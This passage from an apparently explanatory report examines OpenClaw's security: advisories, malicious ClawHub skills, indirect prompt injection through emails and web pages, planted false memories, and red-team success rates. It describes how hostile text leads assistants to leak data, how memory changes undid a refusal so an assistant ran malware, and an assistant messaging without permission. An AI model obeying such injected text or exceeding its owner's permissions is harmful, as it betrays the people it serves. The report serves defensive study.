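Steinberger, who gives these numbers on OpenClaw's blog, argues that many people who report flaws misunderstand the design. Some report that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose, or that someone who already has the owner's token can do harm with it. Steinberger blames the incentives. He says a flaw in such a famous project is "a career trophy" and that the security industry rewards people more for disclosing flaws than for fixing them.

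Other projects have the same trouble with bad reports. The project behind curl, the tool Pi uses to reach online services, stopped paying for reports in January after receiving too many that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes AI models producing a "firehose" of findings, which maintainers have to sort into real flaws and plausible false alarms.

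The point about trophies also has some support, since AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, advertises itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures. But wanting credit doesn't make its findings false, and its system also found 12 flaws with CVE numbers in OpenSSL, which is widely used encryption software.

The 746 rejections are weak evidence for Steinberger's case, because his own project decides which reports are valid. Someone who thinks an assistant shouldn't obey a stranger's email would probably count as valid some of the prompt injection reports that the project's developers close.

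An outside team got a similar result from a different set of reports. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) read 358 public GitHub issues with OpenClaw's security label and judged that 180, about half, described a concrete concern. By comparison, the project published 41% of its private reports. Steinberger is probably right that a large share of the reports are poor.

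His claim that most of the security work counters threats from shared assistants is less convincing, because CVE-2026-25253 and many of the flaws in OpenClaw's messaging channels threatened people who used it alone on a laptop.

### What 470 advisories have in common

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw that was at fault.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
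|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules about commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high.

At least 13 of the messaging flaws arose because OpenClaw decided whether to trust a sender by checking a name that people can change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could give the assistant orders by taking the display name of someone on the allowlist. On Telegram, if a permitted user gave up a username, whoever claimed it next would inherit that user's access.

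The software passed OpenClaw's automated test for the Telegram feature, but the test checked only whether matching by username worked, not whether it was safe. The developers fixed the flaw by accepting only permanent account numbers and wrote a tool to replace the usernames in people's existing settings.

Suwansathit and colleagues say the mistake recurred because the developers wrote the code for each messaging service separately, with no shared check of who was sending a message. A single shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

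The sandbox had a similar history. OpenClaw originally passed its container settings to Docker without checking them, so a bad setting could give the assistant access to the host's files. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six.

About a quarter of the advisories concern the sandbox or the rules about commands. Like Claw Chain, most of these mattered little to owners who kept the default settings. This partly supports Steinberger's complaint that researchers describe unusual set-ups.

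Outsiders can normally read only the advisories a project publishes, so this sample can't show whether the developers rejected valid reports. The counts also depend on where people looked. The first 73 advisories, for instance, came from one coordinated audit. The project usually doesn't treat prompt injection as a vulnerability, so the low count for text the model reads doesn't show that prompt injection is rare.

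### What users and developers report

Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers added the 180 GitHub issues and labelled every item using a standard list of software weaknesses.

Researchers found 521 weaknesses of 59 types in the software. Problems with access, such as weak logins and overly broad permissions, made up 35%. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18%, and failures to separate untrusted content from instructions made up 17%.

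The researchers stress that 521 is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. The Reddit posts average two labels each and the GitHub issues about one, although the posts contain less technical detail. Some posts are also second-hand. One repeats a report that more than 900 gateways were exposed, so a single event could be counted several times if several people discussed it.

The study may also have missed many relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 of the roughly 24,000 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. But if even one in 200 of the rejected posts was relevant, the study missed about 120, compared with the 162 it kept.

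The posts are more useful for showing what goes wrong in everyday use, including failures that would never lead to an advisory. Two users describe problems without mentioning an attacker. One user's assistant got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. The other user had connected an assistant to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

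Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of advice from the comments. The most common advice was to limit what the assistant can access (27%), followed by isolating it (17%). Only 10% of the advice was to require a person's approval. The researchers conclude that users are often compensating for the lack of safeguards that should have been built in.

### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit was part of a programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), that pairs AI-assisted searches for flaws with expert human review. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low.

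Trail of Bits found no critical flaws in its audit of OpenClaw, whereas the developers had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. The software may well have become safer by the time of the audit, but the result also depends on how long this one team looked and where. Trail of Bits is an outside company, but it was working with OpenAI, which supports OpenClaw and employs its creator, Steinberger.

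Some causes recurred across the flaws. When a request passed through multiple steps, the permissions of the person who made it didn't always carry over to later steps. OpenClaw also had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name might not apply to another. In other cases, the software checked one file or action and then used a different one, a problem that also appeared in Claw Chain.

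Long-running tasks could also keep access that the owner had since withdrawn. For example, an owner might remove a former partner from the list of permitted senders while the assistant is still working on the partner's request. Unless the software checks the partner's permission again, the assistant may finish the task.

In the spring, Suwansathit and colleagues had already found confusion over identity, as well as checks that were scattered through the code. Two teams looked at different versions months apart and came to similar conclusions, which is good evidence that the flaws come from the software's design and not just from careless mistakes. More flaws of the same kind are therefore likely.

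OpenClaw version 2026.8.1 fixes all the flaws that needed action, as does version 2026.7.33 for people on the slower release channel. People who use software derived from OpenClaw have to wait for its makers to pass on the fixes. CertiK, a company that reviews software security, compares running such an agent to managing an employee with privileged access. It advises people without technical skills to wait for more mature versions before connecting their accounts.

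### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and reply to one another. It opened on 27 January 2026, and OpenClaw powers many of the agents on it. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, put their number at 770,000 in an interview with Fortune (2026).

The security company Wiz found that the site had left its database exposed. Akhond and colleagues list this among several public failures of agent platforms that together revealed private messages and credentials and gave outsiders access to data.

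The fault was in Moltbook, not in OpenClaw. Anything an assistant had sent to the site could be exposed, even if its owner had the latest version of OpenClaw, a strict allowlist and a working sandbox. Only the people running Moltbook could secure the database, though owners could replace their credentials and disconnect their assistants.

Chalhoub called the conversations on Moltbook "mostly performative" and some of them fake, but he saw the site as a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about. Its agents read each other's posts, so a stolen login is more dangerous there than on an ordinary forum. A thief could presumably post under one agent's name, and the post would then be read by other people's assistants, some of which have access to their owners' files and email.

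## How do malicious add-ons reach users?

Attackers can try to get an owner to install something harmful instead of looking for a flaw in OpenClaw's code. Many have done so through ClawHub, the public collection of skills and plugins.

### Skills and plugins

The core of a skill is SKILL.md, a text file with instructions for the model on what the skill is for, when to use it and which steps to follow. A skill's folder can also hold scripts, templates and examples, but most skills are plain text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found program code in only about 10% of 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026.

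Almost anyone can publish a skill. In February 2026, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old, and nobody reviewed the skill first, according to the security company Snyk (2026). A third-party guide, *ClawHub*, now gives the minimum account age as 14 days. Publishers can't change a published version, but they can release new ones, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*.

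Owners can install a skill with one command and update all their skills with another. Some let the assistant install skills itself. The security company Koi (2026) presents its investigation of ClawHub in the voice of a researcher's OpenClaw assistant, which had been regularly adding new skills.

Plain instructions can do as much harm as code because the assistant already has the tools to carry them out. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill that offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It had the assistant fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without releasing a new version of the skill. The skill contained no virus that an antivirus program could detect,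 and the advice looked ordinary to the owner.

Plugins run inside the gateway, so a malicious plugin can use anything the gateway can, including its stored keys, without influencing the model. A malicious skill usually works only if the model or the owner follows its instructions. A malicious plugin is therefore more dangerous than a malicious skill, but the main public surveys count skills.

### ClawHavoc

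In late January 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers wrote professional-looking instructions that told users to first install a helper program, such as one called "openclaw-agent", which was actually malware. The Windows version could record what the user typed. The Mac version was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents, chat sessions and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets. A sandbox around the assistant wouldn't protect a user who installed the helper by hand.

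Cryptocurrency tools were the most common disguise, with 111 skills. Another 57 posed as YouTube tools and 28 as automatic updaters. The attackers also gave 29 skills names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. Only 17 claimed to connect the assistant to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. But that disguise suited attacks on personal assistants especially well, because an owner would expect such a skill to need mailbox access.

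The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two did what they advertised but also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool, read the file that stored the assistant's keys and sent its contents to an outside address.

Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The new additions included fake security scanners. Koi's scanner, Clawdex, is also a skill, and it checks other skills against Koi's list before installation. Owners therefore have to tell a real scanner from the fakes.

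*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a higher count from the Chinese security company Antiy, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them. For each attempt, the attackers only had to spend time preparing a package, and ClawHub didn't check their identities. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above legitimate ones.

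*MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traces most of them to a few large campaigns that spread ordinary malware. Snyk reports that 91% of the 76 malicious skills it confirmed also used prompt injection, but it counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, and its scanner gives that label to a fake installation step. The two studies may therefore be describing much the same skills, even though their findings seem to disagree.

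### Copies and look-alike names

In June 2026, the company Manifold Security found that 23 of the 1,508 ClawHub listings it checked had names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", even though outsiders had published them. Underhill (2026) calls this practice scope squatting in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. Manifold found no malicious code in the 23 listings, but a publisher could use such a name to win people's trust and add harmful code later. ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed all 23 by 19 June, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-generated news brief.

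TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found other attackers cloning existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but attackers can inflate download counts, so the number of victims may be far lower.

Malicious skills for coding agents can also reach personal assistants. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has made its skill format an open standard for use with different models and platforms. A home-made assistant like Hopper runs on Claude Code itself. Since July 2026, an attacker has been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills that install a password stealer on Windows.

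The security company AIR counted 487 public code collections that still contained this malware on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). GitHub users had made 413 of these by copying other collections. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub login to add the malware to another 20, which belonged to real developers. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one malicious copy was still available on skills.sh, another public collection, after passing three security scans.

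Programmers know these tricks from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. A clear difference with skills is that an assistant treats text as instructions and can act on it without anyone watching. Snyk argues that skills are worse because they inherit all of the assistant's permissions, while traditional packages run in isolation. That overstates the contrast, since Liu and colleagues list npm packages as having full power to run code, and only browser extensions as running in a sandbox.

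Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had similar problems with its skills. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which found weak vetting and showed that developers could change a skill's behavior after Amazon approved it.

### Malicious or merely careless?

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than a third. Much of the gap is because the researchers counted different things.

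In a February report, Snyk found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills and confirmed 76 malicious ones. The report's title gives much higher figures, with prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. According to the report's own tables, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, out of 3,984. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later version by Snyk's researchers (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), keeps the count of 76 and drops the misleading title. It also reports passwords or keys written into 34 ClawHub skills, where the first version gave a share of 10.9%.

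Liu and colleagues collected 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025 and classed 26.1% as vulnerable. The label covers deliberate attacks, careless programming and patterns that could enable harm, and they acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell these apart. A skill could count as vulnerable because it didn't specify which version of another package it needed. They rated 5.2% of the skills as high severity, but that isn't a count of malicious skills either, because the category includes patterns that merely create an immediate risk. Security testing tools had the highest rate of vulnerability, 67.4%, since legitimate ones do many of the same things as malicious ones.

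Studies that confirm each case individually find much smaller shares of malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covers 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April 2026. Its scanner picked out 2,473 candidates, and tests and human review confirmed 627 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven collections. It flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400.

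| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984, mostly on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | The same 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April | 66,157 on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious | 627 (0.9%) |
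| Koc and colleagues, May | 67,453 on ClawHub | Malicious, by automated verdict | 206 (0.3%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven collections | Confirmed malicious | 400 (0.3%) |
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 in two other collections | Malicious, careless or risky | 8,126 (26.1%) |

Koi and Snyk looked at ClawHub within days of each other but got very different counts of malicious add-ons. Snyk says its count is too low because it scanned only a saved copy of the collection, and attackers kept uploading more.

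The share of malicious skills on ClawHub seems to have fallen sharply after February. The collection grew more than twentyfold by the end of May, and a few accounts were responsible for most of the known attacks. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two publishers account for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Excluding those two publishers, about one skill in 880 was malicious. The real number could be higher, because mass-produced skills are easier to detect than a single carefully made one.

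Some published percentages are also based on the wrong total number of skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's statement that ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Koi's count of 824 was less than 8% of the skills on ClawHub at the time.

None of these figures measures how many owners lost anything. A share of listings counts a skill nobody installed the same as one with thousands of users.

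Carelessly written skills can also put an owner at risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 7.1% of ClawHub's skills handled credentials insecurely, for example by asking users to paste in a password. Koc and colleagues describe a genuine skill for controlling a Roku television device, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill could also take commands through Telegram without clear limits on who could send them, and its description didn't make this plain.

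### Scanning and false alarms

On 7 February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs and similar tools. A language model also examines what each skill does. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a virus scanner won't recognise a harmful instruction written in plain language.

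In June, ClawHub added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for hidden instructions, excessive access and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. In a process called ClawScan, an OpenAI model weighs the scanners' results and information about the publisher, then gives a verdict. Before installing a skill, owners can also read a card that lists its publisher, abilities and scan results, according to OpenClaw.

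The scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. The researchers argue that ClawHub needs all three scanners because each looks for something different. That is plausible, but their data can't show which scanner was right, because a language model gave the final verdicts. The 206 also include a browser tool that openly helped users get around websites' bot checks, which breaks ClawHub's rules but doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it.

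ClawHub marked another 25,504 skills as suspicious, more than 120 for every malicious one. The label means people should review a skill before trusting it. Blocking all the suspicious skills would remove over a third of ClawHub's collection, including many useful skills that need broad access to work.

False alarms take up time that moderators could use to look for attacks. According to OpenClaw, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month in spring 2026, and nearly two-thirds of them (about 460) were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. A more lenient check would reduce the appeals but let more malicious skills through. The appeals also don't show how many malicious skills the check missed, which is harder to count because an owner may never learn that a skill stole a password, whereas an author soon notices a wrong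 label.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. Two, which appeared on 17 May, installed password stealers using much the same fake installation step as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated check had passed one of them. Another used the assistants of everyone who installed it to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that benefited its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Trail of Bits found that attackers could evade several skill scanners. OpenClaw has since open-sourced its scanning program, and the instructions for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) use a malicious test skill from Trail of Bits as an example.

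By November, ClawHub was labelling skills "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and separately rating how much power each skill has. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says each audit combines ClawHub's own risk analysis, SkillSpector and a scanner from Tencent, and no longer lists VirusTotal. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain a type of compiled file Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect.

Moderators can hide listings and ban publishers. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes a daily check for signs of abuse by publishers, which can trigger an automatic warning and later automatic action against the account. Acting against accounts makes sense because a few publishers are responsible for most of the malicious skills. By 15 July, ClawHub had removed every malicious skill from the two most prolific publishers in *From Instructions to Exploits*. Only 23 of the 627 malicious skills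 were still identifiable on ClawHub, all with a warning label.

OpenClaw's developers tell owners to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. The typical instruction file is only a page or two long, so this is often practical, and an owner may well notice an odd request to install a helper program. But reading a skill doesn't reveal what it will download later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook's skill, which has the assistant regularly fetch new instructions from the site. Whoever controls the site could use those instructions to redirect every assistant that has the skill.

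## How can an email or web page redirect the assistant?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or web page that the assistant reads. The attack doesn't require the owner to install anything. Developers can make it harder but can't yet rule it out.

### One stream of text

The model receives the developers' instructions, the owner's request and the tools' results as a single sequence of tokens. Labels in the sequence mark which parts came from the owner and which from a tool, and developers can train a model to give the owner's parts more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next. No fixed rule stops a sentence in an email from affecting the next tool call the way a sentence from the owner would.

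In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by surname and pastes whatever the visitor types directly into the command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can change the command and perhaps read every patient's record. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats anything in the surname's place as a name.

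David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests they have similar fixes. He points out that a language model has no separate place for data. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to distrust it, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction itself.

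Strictly separating instructions from data is even harder with a personal assistant, because its owner often wants it to act on what an email says, whereas a database never needs to treat a surname as an instruction. For example, a clinic's confirmation email may tell patients to use a certain address for changes, and a good assistant would use it.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused one could do. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also expects the problem to need ongoing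 work.

### A hostile email in the dentist search

In the dentist example, the mailbox search returns a stranger's email that contains the hostile text. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes this route in OpenClaw. When a user asks the assistant to check recent emails and reply, an email skill fetches the messages, and the model receives the attacker's text as part of a tool result.

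The text can then affect which tool call the model requests next. Without the hostile email, the model would probably request to send a message to the clinic. After reading the hostile email, it might also request to send the owner's private letters to the attacker. Or it might write only to a false clinic address supplied by the attacker. This is harder to notice because the owner is expecting an email to the clinic.

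The mail tool then sends what the model requested, and the assistant may tell the owner only that it has written to the clinic.

Willison advises developers to assume that anyone who gets text into the model's input controls what it does next. This is a sensible rule for designing a system, even though models often ignore injected instructions.

The assistant can also encounter hostile text on a web page, for example when it looks up the clinic's opening hours. The owner may see nothing odd on the page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70% of the injected instructions they found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code.

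### Why limiting senders doesn't stop it

An allowlist of senders doesn't filter what the assistant reads during a task. In the dentist example, only the owner messages the assistant, and the attack still works.

An attacker has to control something the assistant is likely to read, as Jin and colleagues note. With a web page, the attacker has to hope the assistant visits it. Email is easier because the sender needs no permission, as *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

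The owner could let the assistant read only mail from known contacts. This would stop most strangers, but it would also hide the first message from a new clinic, and an attacker could still write from a contact's hacked account.

Outsiders can also add text to a user's calendar by sending an invitation. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI agent. In the test, a single malicious calendar invitation caused the agent to reveal a user's saved passwords.

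### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the assistant to send the private data out. The assistant needs all three features to do the dentist errand.

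| Feature | Where the dentist errand needs it | What the owner loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The calendar, the mailbox and the partner's number | The assistant can't find the appointment |
| Untrusted content | Emails from the clinic and anyone else | The assistant can't read the clinic's confirmation |
| Outside communication | The email to the clinic and the message to the partner | The owner has to send both |

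A mailbox the assistant can both read and send from has all three features by itself. Removing the assistant's ability to send email may not stop data from leaving. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web address, even just to load an image, can pass stolen information to an attacker.

By June 2025, Willison had collected reports of such weaknesses in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. Researchers found these weaknesses, so the reports don't show that criminals had used them. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the weaknesses, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. An owner who connects OpenClaw to a mailbox, a browser and a few skills may create a new route that no company is responsible for closing.

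Willison therefore advises against combining the three. This is good advice for preventing theft, but following it strictly would rule out much of what people want from an assistant.

The trifecta also covers only some prompt injection attacks. Even if an assistant can't send anything, a hostile email could still make it delete appointments or give its owner false information.

### Notes that act later

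If an assistant does something strange just after reading an email, the owner has some chance of finding the cause. Memory makes the cause much harder to find. When the assistant saves a claim from an email as a note, the harness can include the note in later conversations without the email it came from. The model then reads the stranger's claim alongside true facts about the owner.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives a hypothetical example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a firm as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the owner's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that firm.

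Zhang and colleagues tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in real assistant software. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its visible reply, and was influenced by the memory in a later session. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases against OpenClaw with the model GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit. It also worked on NanoClaw and Hermes.

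The researchers followed each attack with a question chosen to make the assistant use the false memory. A real attacker can't control what the owner asks, and a planted note about a travel firm has no effect until the owner needs to travel. The 56 cases therefore show that the attack is practical, but a planted note would probably matter less often in ordinary use.

The researchers also assume that owners don't see the assistant's tool calls and rarely inspect its memory. That seems realistic, because OpenClaw continually adds to its notes and a false note about a travel firm wouldn't stand out.

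OpenClaw's "dreaming" process leaves out untrusted material when it selects daily notes for long-term memory. This may not prevent such attacks, because the assistant can also edit its memory files directly while handling an email.

Scheduled runs let hostile text reach the assistant when nobody is watching. For example, an owner might have the assistant check for urgent mail every hour and report only if it finds some. The assistant may then read a hostile email before the owner does. If it reports nothing, the owner may not know that it has read the email.

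*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which ran scheduled "heartbeat" checks in the same session as the owner's conversation. Text from a check could stay in that session and later enter long-term memory. OpenClaw's developers changed what the checks left in the transcript, but the researchers argue that the wider risk remained because the checks and the conversation still shared a context. The results may not apply to the current version, which no longer uses the heartbeat.

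A change to memory can also undo a refusal. In February 2026, the security company Lakera tested OpenClaw with a small model on a lab machine. A Discord user with no special rights asked the assistant to run a malicious program, and it refused. Over several conversations, the assistant's memory came to describe this user as trusted. The assistant then ran the program, which gave the user remote control of the machine.

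Lakera's experiment is a single demonstration, and the assistant was running with administrator rights. The attacker also had to write to the assistant directly, so an allowlist that excluded the attacker would have prevented the attack. That allowlist wouldn't have helped against the emails in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* calls memory an "accelerant" for the lethal trifecta. With memory, the three features also no longer have to be present at the same time. For example, a cautious owner might let the assistant browse the web only in sessions without access to email. But if all sessions share a memory, a web page could get the assistant to save a note that redirects it the next time it opens the mailbox.

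### What OpenClaw does about it

OpenClaw's developers write in a May 2026 security guide that prompt injection "is not solved", but they have added some protections to the text the model receives.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside text, usually with a security warning. David C cites Microsoft research showing that marking text as data can make injection harder but doesn't prevent it. Owners can turn the markers off for incoming Gmail messages and scheduled jobs, though OpenClaw advises against this except for brief, isolated debugging.

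OpenClaw also removes the common special tokens of several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, from outside text before it reaches the model. These tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends in a chat. Some software for self-hosting models treats such a token as genuine even when it appears inside an email, so a sender could make part of the email look like a message from the owner or an instruction from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic filter these tokens themselves.

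This part of the problem resembles SQL injection, because software can find and remove a known set of symbols. Software can't filter out instructions in ordinary English this way, because a sender can phrase them in too many ways to list.

OpenClaw recommends using the strongest recent model available for assistants with tools, because smaller and older models are easier to hijack. People who run a small model at home to save money or keep their email private will have trouble following that advice. Strong models can also be hijacked, and Zhang and colleagues' attack usually worked against GPT-5.4. OpenClaw also suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted text and pass a summary to the assistant.

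### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have searched the public web for injected instructions and found thousands, though very few that try to steal data.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive called Common Crawl, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. In the archive alone, about eight pages in every million contained one. The researchers also sorted the instructions by apparent aim:

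| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or degrade their output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the AI system's task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Some instructions had more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total. Most of the disruptive ones told AI systems to produce nonsense, which would only annoy an assistant's owner. Another 157 contained harmful commands, such as one to delete files. These would do far more damage through an assistant with a shell than through a program that only collects web pages.

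In tests where 13 models summarised web pages containing injected instructions, the models followed those instructions at most 8% of the time. The search for these pages used a list of 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed attacks with original wording.

Google reported similar results from its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and efforts to guide AI systems or keep them away. The few attempts at theft were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very low base.

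Check Point Research reports a much steeper rise. In May 2026, it detected longer malicious payloads about five times as often as in March, in nearly 1% of the prompts it saw. Detections of short payloads stayed about the same.

A detection here means that Check Point's own security product flagged a prompt as malicious, whether or not a person confirmed the attack or a model obeyed it. The full report's chart shows median detection rates for "short" and "long" payloads but doesn't give the length that separates them.

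Check Point inferred from the length of these prompts that they were indirect injections, because attacks through documents and web pages tend to involve long prompts. Its blog reasonably describes the rise as "consistent with" indirect injection becoming a routine form of attack. But the full report also states outright that such attacks have moved to "routine use", which the detections can't establish.

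Other explanations are possible. Check Point notes that prompts grew longer as companies adopted agents, and a longer prompt may give a detector more text to misjudge. The 2026 figures may also include prompts from people playing Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people try to trick AI agents. Rojas-Carulla's *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* describes an earlier Check Point analysis that combined data from the game with attacks on protected systems. That analysis covered late 2025, so it doesn't show whether the 2026 figures include players.

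The evidence of attempts to plant memories is firmer, and it involves ordinary businesses. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft report of 50 cases in which 31 companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, telling the user's AI system to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies wanted to influence later recommendations, much like the travel firm in Forcepoint's example. Check Point Research also cites ten confirmed cases of injected instructions aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys.

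The web searches don't cover private inboxes, where personal assistants are probably most exposed. Researchers can't search people's mail, so the few attempted thefts found on web pages are weak evidence about email. Owners may not notice an attack, because the only trace might be a message to an unfamiliar address in the sent folder, and a hijacked assistant with full access to the mailbox could delete it.

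## How often do these attacks succeed in tests, and which defences help?

Because there is so little evidence from real inboxes, researchers test assistants by attacking them. Published attack success rates range from 0% to more than 80%. The tests differ in what counts as a success and in whether attackers could try something new after a failure.

### 205 dangerous requests

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five Chinese products based on it. The cases cover the usual stages of a cyberattack, from scouting a network to destroying files. The researchers tested OpenClaw with two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

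| What the attacker wanted | Cases | Successes with GPT-5.4 mini | Successes with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout a target | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Explore the machine and its network | 29 | 16 | 14 |
| Avoid detection | 28 | 4 | 6 |
| Take passwords and keys | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Collect data | 11 | 1 | 3 |
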